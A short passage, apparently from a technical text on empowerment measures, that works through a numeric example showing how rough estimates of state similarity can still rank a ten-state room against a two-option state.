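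A rough estimate of similarity is sometimes enough to rank two states. If each of the ten states in the room instead has its own shade of green, with similarity z between any two, the adjusted one-step empowerment in the room is log₂(10/(1 + 9z)). State X, with its choice between red and green, scores 1 bit if those two colours have similarity 0. The room scores higher than X only if z is below 4/9, so someone who estimates z at 0.8 and someone who estimates it at 0.95 will get different scores for the room, but both will rank X first.
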